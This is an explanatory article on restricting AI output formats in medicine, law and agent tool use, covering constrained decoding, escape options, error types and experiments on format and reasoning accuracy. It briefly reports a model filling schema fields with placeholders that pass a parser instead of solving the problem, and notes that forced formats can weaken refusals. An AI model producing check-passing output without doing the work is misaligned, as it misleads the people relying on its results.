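# Restricting the output format of AI systems as a safety control in medicine, law and agentic tool use

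## What it means to restrict an AI system's output

Output restriction is any limit on the form or range of what an AI system can return, from a word cap to a fixed list of answers. The large language models behind today's chatbots normally return free text, without a fixed wording or structure. In medicine, law and software that acts on its own, developers often want a narrower range of outputs. A clinic may accept only an urgency level from a system, rather than a paragraph of advice. A company may let an AI agent, a model that acts by calling other programs, carry out only a short list of operations on customer accounts.

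Limits on an AI system's output are meant to reduce the ways it can do harm, and they can make some errors impossible. But they can also leave the worst errors possible, or turn an obvious failure into one that nobody notices. The result depends on the form of the limit and how the software enforces it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are short runs of characters, often a word or part of one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal description, in which the model is a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling picks at random according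 to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten.

The model outputs only token probabilities, which ordinary software turns into text. A developer can intervene before the model runs (by changing the prompt), after it produces the probabilities but before the software chooses a token, or after the text is complete.

### The forms of restriction

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest form of restriction. "Answer in one sentence" or "return only JSON" (a common text format for labelled data) makes some continuations more likely but forbids none. Prompting for JSON doesn't guarantee it because the model still samples from a distribution, according to an introduction to the subject on the blog of vLLM, an engine for running language models.

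A length cap is a firmer restriction because the software stops generation after a set number of tokens, regardless of content. A cap that falls in the middle of a sentence can therefore cut off a warning at the end of it.

A system can also check output against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. The model writes freely, a program compares the result with the schema, and a mismatch leads to a retry or an error message. Constrained decoding applies the same check while the model is writing, by giving every token that would break the schema a probability of zero before the decoder chooses the next one.

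A closed list is a fixed set of answers, drugs or actions from which the system must choose. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) distinguishes a JSON schema, which restricts how a model may write an answer, from a list of ten tool names, which limits the answers it can give. Vetted text is stricter still. People write or approve the wording in advance and the system shows it unchanged, so the model only chooses a passage.

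At the far end stands a rule that halts output. An ordinary program inspects the draft and withholds it when some condition holds, for instance when a dose exceeds a maximum. The case then usually goes to a person, which is escalation. (Amazon Pharmacy runs rules of this kind on medication directions.)

This order is rough, because the form of a limit doesn't determine how strictly it is enforced. A developer can put a closed list in the prompt, which the model may not follow, or enforce the list token by token. Both could be described as "choosing from approved options". *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that commercial tools differ by vendor and version in how strictly they hold a model to a schema.

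### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding also goes by "structured" and "guided" decoding. It has four steps, and the last three repeat for every token.

1. **Rule.** The developer states what counts as valid, usually as a schema or a grammar, and software compiles this into a form that can track which tokens may come next.
2. **Mask.** The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
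3. **Renormalise.** It divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. **Sample.** The decoder picks a token from what is left.

The mask allows a token if at least one valid completion would remain after it. Nagy and colleagues use the task of writing a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the text so far is "1+2", the mask forbids a plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 one of the terms. It allows another 2, because the text can still grow into "1+221".

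Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the procedure as a formula. Let p(z) be the model's probability for token z given everything before it, and A the set of tokens allowed at that point. The constrained probability q(z) is then

q(z) = p(z) / α if z is in A, and q(z) = 0 otherwise,

where α is the sum of p(a) over all tokens a in A.

They call α the feasible mass. It is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the rule permits. The mask changes little when α is close to 1, but when α is small, the software scales up a small amount of probability to fill the whole distribution. The distortion at that step (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old) equals log(1/α), and these distortions add up over the length of the output.

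*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that a mask restricts what the decoder can emit without changing the model's underlying probabilities, and that it does not guarantee that the output will finish or that its content will be correct. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking token by token is also not the same as finding the model's most likely valid answer.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 60% chance of starting a prescription with drug A and a 40% chance of starting it with drug B, and the rule permits both names. After A, the model puts only 10% of its probability on doses the rule permits, compared with 100% after B. Masking still starts with A 60% of the time, because at least one permitted dose can follow it, and then forces a permitted dose. Among the valid prescriptions the model would write without masking, only 13% (0.06 out of 0.46) would start with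 A.

Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether masks also disturb the reasoning that leads up to an answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that removing invalid outputs can improve answers.

### Doubt that comes out as a decision

In a simplified example, a model has read an unclear prescription and must fill in the dose, and each possible answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.92 to "ask the pharmacist", 0.05 to "5 mg" and 0.03 to "10 mg". In free text, it would nearly always ask the pharmacist.

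Now the developer restricts the field to the two doses. The feasible mass is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and renormalising gives:

- "5 mg": 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625
- "10 mg": 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375

A greedy decoder returns "5 mg" every time. The receiving program gets a well-formed dose from the approved list, the same output it would get if the model had given that dose a probability near 1. This is a forced choice, meaning a closed list with no option to decline, and the 0.92 is lost unless someone logged it.

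It may be worthwhile to log how much probability a mask removes from the first token of each answer. Lee measured this in a test where small models had to choose a tool or decline. The removed share strongly predicted harm to an individual answer when it was above about 0.48, but had no predictive value below that. This threshold comes from an exploratory analysis of small models, so it should not be applied to other systems, but a developer with access to the raw probabilities could at least treat a large removed share as grounds for escalation.

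### Escape options

The more common remedy is to add an escape option, a permitted output such as "cannot tell" or "refer to a person". If the developer adds "ask the pharmacist" to the two doses, the feasible mass returns to 1 and the three outputs have their original probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03.

The escape option works this well only because it matches the words the model was going to use. Suppose instead that the model puts 0.90 on "ask the pharmacist" and 0.02 on "cannot tell", and the developer permits only "cannot tell" alongside the doses. The feasible mass is then 0.10, so the model declines with probability 0.2 and names a dose four times in five. In practice, the prompt lists the options, which shifts the probabilities towards them, so developers have to measure how much an escape option helps.

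In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added an explicit option to abstain to medical exam questions and found that it generally raised both the models' measured uncertainty and their rate of safe abstention. Adding this option had a much larger effect than removing key details from the question, although a few models, including GPT-4.1, did not follow the pattern.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of an escape option affects how often models choose it. The researchers took difficult published clinical cases and replaced the right answer with an escape option. GPT-5.2 chose that option in over 50% of cases when it read "None of the Above", 25% when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance", although any of the three would have kept it from committing to a wrong diagnosis. The models chose the request for help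 least often, though a cautious designer would try that wording first. When "I don't know" and "None of the Above" were both available, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to clinical practice.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions, told nine models to abstain if no listed option was right, and announced a penalty for choosing a wrong one. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Ignorance explains only part of this, since the range was still 8.6% to 45.5% on questions that a model had answered correctly every time with the right option present. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect, but stating explicitly that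 there might be no valid option helped considerably. On the same reliably solved questions, adding that statement cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2% with the penalty alone to 9.1%.

Enforcing a list of allowed outputs can make a model less likely to decline, even when the list includes an option to do so. In Lee's experiment, the prompt told small models to answer "None" when no tool fitted, and the enforced list included "None". On English questions, the smallest model's correct declines fell by 29.5 percentage points compared with free generation. Stopping the answer after one line accounted for 6 of those points, and the list accounted for the rest. At 4 billion parameters, the largest size with this full comparison, the loss was 8.8 points in English, and there was no clear loss in Korean. The list made the models more likely to pick a tool, so they also chose the right one more often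 when one existed.

### Refusals when a schema is in force

Language models also refuse some requests on safety grounds, and a refusal does not fit into a field such as "dose". The large providers therefore let a refusal break the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, a refused request returns the stop reason "refusal" and an ordinary success code, and its text may not match the schema because the refusal takes precedence. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide describes a separate "refusal" field that the calling program can check. Both companies warn that output may also be incomplete and invalid if it reaches the token limit, and OpenAI lists interruption by a content filter as another case.

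A schema guarantee has exceptions, and the developer has to write code to handle each. A program that checks only whether the request succeeded will pass a refusal along as if it were data. Anthropic says that Claude keeps its safety properties under a schema. In general, though, a forced format can weaken a model's refusals.

A model that can refuse unsafe requests still needs an escape option, because a question about a dose can be legitimate even when the model is unsure of the answer. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and can make up values when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a set sentence in such cases, which is in effect an escape option built by hand.

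### Four kinds of error

Errors in restricted systems fall into four kinds.

**Malformed** output breaks the required structure, for example by giving a price as text where the schema requires a number. Constrained decoding prevents almost all such errors. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models without constraints, and was 100% for every model with them.

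An **out-of-set** error is one that the restriction makes impossible, such as naming a drug that is not on the list. However, Anthropic does not guarantee that the output will match the capitalisation of the listed values, so a program that makes a case-sensitive comparison may reject a correct answer.

A **valid but wrong** output satisfies the restriction but is still mistaken. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example from a small model that filled in calendar entries. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced an entry that any calendar program would have accepted, with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes.

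Ray's larger experiment, on three models of under 2 billion parameters, shows how a restriction can turn invalid outputs into valid but wrong ones. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid, with 12.0% valid and right and 49.5% valid and wrong. Enforcing the schema raised validity to 100%, but 11.0% of outputs were right and 88.9% wrong. Nearly all of the added valid outputs were wrong answers that a parser would previously have rejected, and a team that tracked only the validity rate would have seen this as an improvement. These were weak models on tasks too hard for them, and a stronger model would have had more right answers among its invalid outputs for the schema to recover.

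**Omitted** content is content that should be in the output but is missing. One of Chavan's tasks called for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema required only one action. Requiring more fields does not guarantee that the model will fill them with useful content. On the same task, another small model produced both actions under constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from long documents, suggests that enforcing a schema may create a related problem by preventing a model from skipping a field it cannot fill or leaving it null.

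| Form of restriction | Malformed | Out-of-set | Valid but wrong | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Fewer, no guarantee | Fewer, no guarantee | Sometimes fewer | Sometimes fewer |
| Length cap | Can cause them | No direct effect | Leaves less room for them | Can cause them |
| Schema checked afterwards | Catches them | Catches them if the schema lists the permitted values | Misses them | Catches missing required fields |
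| Constrained decoding | Prevents them if the output finishes | Prevents them if the rule lists the permitted values | Misses them | Forces required fields to appear, with any content |
| Closed list, enforced | Prevents them | Prevents them | Misses them | Can cause them, since nothing off the list can appear |
| Vetted text | Prevents them | Prevents them | Reduces errors of wording, not a wrong choice of passage | Keeps in whatever the writers included |
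| Halting rule | Stops those it tests for | Stops those it tests for | Stops those it tests for | Stops those it tests for |

A developer can turn some valid but wrong outputs into out-of-set ones by writing more knowledge into the rule. If a schema requires only that a dose be a number, 500 mg in place of 5 mg is valid but wrong. Adding a maximum of 20 mg makes the same mistake out-of-set. OpenAI's schemas accept a minimum and a maximum for numbers. Anthropic's do not, so the developer has to check the maximum after the output is generated. Neither method catches a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for the patient, such as 10 mg when the patient needed 5 mg.

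### Coverage and error rates

A system that may decline or halt does not answer everything, and a single error rate no longer describes it. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself and does not stop on or escalate. Beside it belongs the error rate among answered cases, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers. (In the statistical method that Machcha and colleagues use, "coverage" means something else, the chance that a set of candidate answers contains the true one.)

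In a hypothetical comparison, a free-text system answers 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 4%. A restricted system given the same cases answers 800, gets 16 of those wrong, and escalates the other 200 to people. Its coverage is 80%, and its error rate on the cases it answers is 2%. People make 5 errors on the escalated cases, so the restricted system and the people together make 21 errors, compared with 40 for the free-text system.

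These figures do not establish that the restriction halved the system's error rate. Suppose the free-text system also got 16 of the same 800 cases wrong, and its other 24 errors were among the 200 hard cases. Then the restriction would have improved no answers, and the entire gain would have come from handing the hard cases to people, who made 5 errors on them compared with the system's 24. Measuring the restriction's effect on the answers requires comparing both systems on the same 800 cases, which published evaluations do not always allow.

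The total also depends on how well the reviewers handle the escalated cases. If they had made 24 errors on those cases, the two arrangements would have tied at 40, and rushed or poorly informed reviewers could do worse. However accurate they are, they must spend time on one case in five. The total also gives every error equal weight, although one tenfold overdose may matter more than twenty awkward instructions.

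### What a clean record can prove

Serious errors are often so rare that a study records none. Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is unlikely at any rate that puts this chance below 5%, so the upper limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n.

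A system that answers 800 cases without a dangerous error may still have a true dangerous-error rate of up to 0.375%. At 100,000 cases a year, that rate would produce 375 dangerous errors. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, a trial would need about 30,000 cases with no failures. A single failure raises the upper limit on the rate to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases tested.

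The rule assumes that future cases resemble those in the trial and that somebody would have noticed a failure. The second assumption is doubtful for valid but wrong outputs, because they look the same as correct ones until someone checks them against the patient's record or the original request. Out-of-set errors need different evidence. If software enforces a closed list, finding no unlisted drugs in 10,000 outputs confirms that the software works, but the wrong drugs chosen from the list still have to be counted.

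## Experiments on whether fixed formats make models reason worse

A restriction that blocks one kind of error can still do harm if it makes the model worse at the task itself. Researchers have tested for this since 2024, mostly by having a model answer the same questions once in free text and once in a required format such as JSON, then comparing the accuracy. Their results range from large gains to losses of more than 50 percentage points. Much of that spread seems to come from whether the format lets the model work through a problem before answering, and from how the researchers score a right answer in the wrong format.

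### The first experiments

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared plain text with three ways of getting structured output. One was "JSON mode", a setting in commercial interfaces that makes a model return valid JSON. Another was an instruction in the prompt to fill in a given schema. In the loosest, the model answered in plain language and then converted its answer into the required format. The study tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, usually with nine variations of the prompt.

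The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school maths word problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and tracking objects through a series of swaps. On GSM8K, telling models to fill in a JSON schema cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76.6% to 49.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy hardly changed. The two-step method scored about the same as plain text for most models.

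Fixed formats often improved accuracy on classification tasks. In one such task, DDXPlus, the model must choose the most likely of 49 diseases given a patient profile. JSON mode raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on it from 41.6% to 84.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 44.1% to 51.9%. Tam and colleagues suggest that the models made fewer mistakes in selecting an answer because the format narrowed the options.

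One of the largest losses was on Last Letter, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in plain text and 1.8% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. This order explains the loss, because each token depends only on the text before it, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

Parsing failures may explain another large loss. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON replies on that task failed to parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing failures were not the main cause of the losses overall. This is clearly true for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 28.0% although only 0.15% of the JSON replies failed to parse.

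They also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a full schema. The differences were much smaller. With the schema, scores fell by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on object tracking, and rose by 3.0 on Last Letter.

### The reply from dottxt

dottxt, a company that sells constrained decoding software, disputed the findings. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B and found small gains from structure: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on object tracking.

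Kurt mainly objected that the original prompts were unequal. The plain-text prompt described the expected answer format. A JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter required the model to use "the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt's version included the schema and a worked example, with the reasoning field first. He also objected that JSON mode is a product of training and gives no firm guarantee, so results from it are weak evidence about constrained decoding.

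He then showed how much the scoring method affected measured accuracy. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model to extract answers from the text. On the same set of their recorded plain-text replies, accuracy was 57% with that model, 35% with a strict search pattern, and 61% with a looser pattern.

dottxt has a commercial interest in the answer, although Kurt published the code for his reruns. His case against the prompts is strong. His case that structure improves accuracy is weaker, because it rests on one small model, and the 4-point gain on Last Letter amounts to six answers out of 150.

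### Why a bare answer limits what a model can compute

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to reason worse when a format leaves no room for intermediate steps. A language model runs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token it writes. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to compute the whole answer in one pass through those layers.

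They proved that a model under this kind of rule can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. They give the example of deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links, which is thought to lie outside the class. A model that can write intermediate steps does not have this limit, because it can use its own output as working memory. With enough steps, some model of this type can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

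The remedy follows from the proof. The developer replaces G, the rule for the final answer, with RG, where R is a stretch of reasoning and G applies only to what comes after it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on two symbolic reasoning benchmarks and improved accuracy by up to 10 points over both free text and ordinary constrained decoding.

The theorem describes what is possible as problems grow, so it doesn't give an error rate for an ordinary question. It applies equally to a model that answers "yes" immediately with no mask in place, because the limit comes from skipping the intermediate reasoning. A schema that puts a reasoning field before the answer avoids the problem, as does a model that reasons in hidden text before its visible output.

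### Separating the request from the enforcement

A required format can affect a model through the request in the prompt or through enforcement by the decoder. The early experiments often changed both at once. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated them by running the same prompt with and without enforcement. (This is a different study from Lee's test of tool choice, *Repair, Not Improvement*.)

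The study tested six models with downloadable weights, ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three tasks tested reasoning, using 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, and a fourth tested writing.

Testing the six open models on three reasoning tasks in four formats gave 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format, and in the other three it appeared only when the format was enforced. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Adding worked examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

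Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance comes mainly from asking for a format in the prompt. That describes the average, but enforcement added substantially to the loss for JSON on the maths problems. By their figures, the six models lost a mean of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0 when the decoder also enforced it. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points from the request and 22.8 with enforcement. Most software uses JSON, so developers cannot safely assume that enforcement adds little to the loss.

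The researchers in this study scored replies leniently, searching for an answer even in those that did not parse. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the accuracy figures do not reflect this benefit. For the maths problems, the researchers replaced an automatic answer extractor with a language model judge because the extractor had missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup. That change alone cut the measured loss on maths from 10.1 points to 6.6.

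Format requests also affected writing. Qwen3-32B's writing score fell by 6.8 points when the prompt asked for LaTeX. Removing the markup from the responses barely changed the judge's scores, so the text itself was worse.

### Reasoning first, format second

Lee and colleagues tested two ways to let a model reason before it formats its answer. In the two-pass method, the model answers freely and a second call converts the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. In the other method, "thinking" is turned on, so the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible output. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles, and it did not restore the quality of the writing.

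Their data suggest why this works. Structured replies were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens. The model was most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the format made its reply much shorter or longer. With thinking on, the model did more hidden reasoning on harder questions, whatever format the prompt asked for.

Ray found the same pattern in very small models and calls it "reason free, constrain late". In a small side experiment, accuracy was 26.8% with a schema that had only an answer field, 36.5% with a schema that also included a rationale, and 40.7% when the answer was formatted after the model had solved the problem. All three methods produced valid output at least 97% of the time.

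The two-pass method needs an extra model call and roughly doubles the number of tokens. In medicine or law, someone has to check that the conversion preserves the answer, since the second call can drop a qualification that the first one included.

### Newer closed models

The commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study mostly lost no accuracy. When the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The companies publish too little about training to tell whether the newer models avoid the loss because they were trained specifically to use formats or for some other reason.

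The exception was GPT-5.4 nano when the format was enforced. It did well with JSON, but its maths accuracy fell by 59.4 points with XML and 28.7 with LaTeX. It stopped doing the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which a parser would have accepted as valid answers. Given the same XML prompt, it scored 29.5% and GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI tuned the newer model's structured output for JSON and that this did not carry over to other formats. The two other companies' interfaces enforced only JSON, so nobody knows whether their models would have failed in the same way.

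### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

*Constrained Decoding*, an October 2026 paper by Nguyen and three colleagues, contains a proof that enforcement by itself does no harm under certain conditions. The proof holds the prompt fixed, along with any reasoning the model has already written. Let the correct answer be the tokens s₁, s₂, … s_T. Without a mask, the probability of writing it is

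P(correct) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(s_T),

where each factor depends on the tokens before it. A mask divides each factor by the feasible mass α at that step, the total probability of the tokens the rule permits. If the rule permits the correct answer, it never sets any of these factors to zero, so

P_masked(correct) = P(correct) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T).

Each α is a probability above 0 and at most 1, so their product is at most 1. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by this product never lowers it.

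In a hypothetical example, the correct answer is "5 mg", and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and then "mg" a probability of 0.9. Without a mask, the chance of a correct answer is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the permitted first tokens have a total probability of 0.8 and the mask removes nothing at the second step, the chance rises to 0.54 / 0.8, or 0.675.

The condition that the rule must permit the correct answer is easy to meet in a maths test, where the answer is a number and the field accepts numbers. It is much harder to meet in the cases that matter most for safety, where a patient may need a drug that is not on the list, a record may lack the information needed for any decision, or the right response may be to refuse. In the earlier example of the unclear prescription, restricting the field to two doses cut the probability of "ask the pharmacist" to zero, and it stays at zero after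 dividing by α.

*Constrained Decoding* includes a small test of what happens when the format rule excludes the right label. Four models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask blocked those two words and permitted only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though the permitted words could express the same judgement. The authors regard this as promising for filtering prohibited content, because the models kept most of their accuracy. However, a closed list of drugs would usually contain no synonym for a drug it left out.

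The division in the proof also raises the probability of every wrong answer that the rule permits. If "50 mg" had a probability of 0.16 in the example above, that probability would rise to 0.2 with no further masking. Without the mask, the removed outputs might have failed to parse and gone to a person. The mask therefore increases both accuracy and the chance that the system delivers a tenfold overdose.

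Finally, the proof assumes that the reasoning is already fixed. If the mask also covers the reasoning, it may remove good or bad lines of thought, so it could make answers better or worse. In the paper's experiments, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised most scores on competition maths but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### How unreadable answers change the comparison

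The experiments in *Constrained Decoding* support the proof, but the scoring favours enforcement because it counts as wrong any reply that the parser cannot read. This includes correct JSON inside a Markdown code fence (the marks that tell a program to display text as code).

On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON but the decoder did not enforce it, and only 0.2% of its replies could be parsed. It scored 86.7% when the decoder enforced JSON and required the answer to be a non-negative whole number. Without enforcement, it scored 82.9% when it could reason in plain text and add the JSON at the end, so it was able to do the maths.

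When a model already followed the format, enforcing it changed little. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% on Last Letter in JSON whether or not the format was enforced. Scores rose more when the rule also included knowledge about the answer. Requiring exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0% when it reasoned in plain text first. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the four-letter rule produced "oyaa".

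Strict scoring counts only right answers that a program can use, which suits a developer whose software discards output it cannot read. Lenient scoring also counts right answers in broken JSON, so it is better for finding out whether a format harms reasoning. In Ray's main experiment, enforcing the format barely changed accuracy under strict scoring but cut it from 19.7% to 11.0% under lenient scoring.

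### Two studies in which enforcement did the damage

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a study of how serving software affects model results, Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues about where the harm to reasoning arises. He tested three open models on 200 GSM8K questions with free-text answers, with JSON requested, and with JSON enforced, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

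| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Change from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | −1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | −25.3 points |

The request helped two of the models. Enforcement lowered the scores of all three, and Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest, lost correct answers on about a quarter of the questions. Verma regards the gpt-oss-20b result as noisy. He also reports that in his first run he mistakenly left thinking on for Qwen3-8B, and the token limit cut off most replies before they reached an answer. The resulting free-text score of only 27.2% could have been misread as evidence of a large benefit from JSON.

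When calling software tools, the same Llama model chose the right function and arguments 55.5% of the time with or without a schema constraining its output, because its calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Enforcing JSON also slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

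Ray (May 2026) found a similar effect in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The score of the largest, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0% to 23.7% when the decoder enforced an answer-only schema. In a calendar task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model filled in meeting details correctly in 91.5% of 200 cases when the prompt asked for JSON, and in 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. All outputs were valid in both conditions, so unreadable answers cannot explain the difference. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only error was the meeting's duration.

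While some small models lost accuracy, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained accuracy from the schema because its unconstrained JSON was so often broken. Its score also depended on which of two serving programs ran it.

### What could reconcile the findings

The losses that Verma and Ray found seem to contradict the proof in *Constrained Decoding*, since their prompts asked for the same JSON that the decoder enforced. The losses probably occurred because the mask blocked some correct replies. A mask works on the exact text, so it can block a right answer written in a form the rule does not allow.

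One such reply is an explanation followed by JSON. *Constrained Decoding* documents models that, when asked for JSON, solve the problem in prose and add the JSON at the end. A model cannot do this when the format is enforced from the first token. That could explain the loss in Llama 3.1 8B, although Verma's results do not establish this.

The calendar task needs a different explanation, because every unconstrained reply already satisfied the schema. A mask that permitted all valid replies would not have lowered accuracy. Software for constrained decoding often enforces a set field order and spacing, which a schema check does not, and a small model may do worse when it has to write in an unfamiliar order. The software could also have a fault. In either case, the developer would need to test the serving program itself, since the proof covers only an ideal mask.

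The effect of a fixed format also depends on the difficulty of the task and the model's spare capacity. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared JSON with a prose prompt of similar length that asked for the same analysis, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer prompt. On easy maths, JSON changed accuracy by no more than 4 points for any of four models. On hard maths, JSON did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-4o mini scored 62.3% with ordinary reasoning, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points with JSON when the token limit was four times as high.

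The effect of a fixed format can depend heavily on the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points on Fan's hard maths problems but none on Lee and colleagues' maths problems. Fan's 1,774-character JSON prompt required the known values, the approach, and every step with a check, while Lee and colleagues required only the reasoning and the answer. Most of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the token limit before they finished.

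Fan's most restrictive condition forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call. The model wrote the function's arguments without reasoning first and scored 10%, the worst result of any condition, compared with 60% in free text. When the call was optional, the model mostly answered without calling the function and scored 57%. Agents often act through function calls, so developers who force a call for a hard decision should let the model reason first.

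Training and the type of task explain some of the remaining differences. Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constraints often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models often lost accuracy on generation tasks but stayed stable on classification. Chavan's tasks mostly involved copying or arranging information, and enforcing the format raised a 1-billion-parameter model's content score from 0.77 to 0.99. Some of the gains in that study came from format alone. Two models scored zero on a receipt because they wrote prices as text, and scored full marks once the decoder forced them to write numbers.

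Some reported effects may also be smaller than they look. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference and found no causal effect of the format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was more resilient than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The evidence suggests that a simple format reduces a capable model's performance only slightly when the model has already done its reasoning and the format permits the right answer. The risk is greater with small models, hard problems, elaborate schemas, formats the model rarely saw in training, and token masks applied before the model starts reasoning.

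### Models and tasks that the experiments left out

The open models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested were mainly small, cheap versions. The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Fan found that JSON cut Opus 4.7's score on competition maths from 96.2% to 91.0%, but this difference of seven answers out of 133 is too small to settle whether fixed formats still make leading models less accurate on problems near their limits.

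These experiments include almost no clinical or legal work. Tam and colleagues tested diagnosis with DDXPlus, but on models from 2024, with a short patient profile and a fixed list of diseases. Fan's tests included 100 multiple-choice law questions, pooled with questions on physics and philosophy. On the combined set, JSON slightly raised the scores of the two Claude models but lowered GPT-4o's by 10.7 points and GPT-4o mini's by 19.3. Apart from separate research on emergency triage, no experiment here had a model read a full patient record, write medication directions, renew a prescription or advise a client under a required format.

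Each question in the maths and logic tests at the centre of the dispute also has a right answer that the format can express, which is often not true of real cases. The tests count every wrong answer equally and give no credit for passing a case to a person. A model could keep its full score on all of them and still pick a drug from a closed list when none of the drugs was safe.

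## Short answers and the colour-coded alerts at Penda Health

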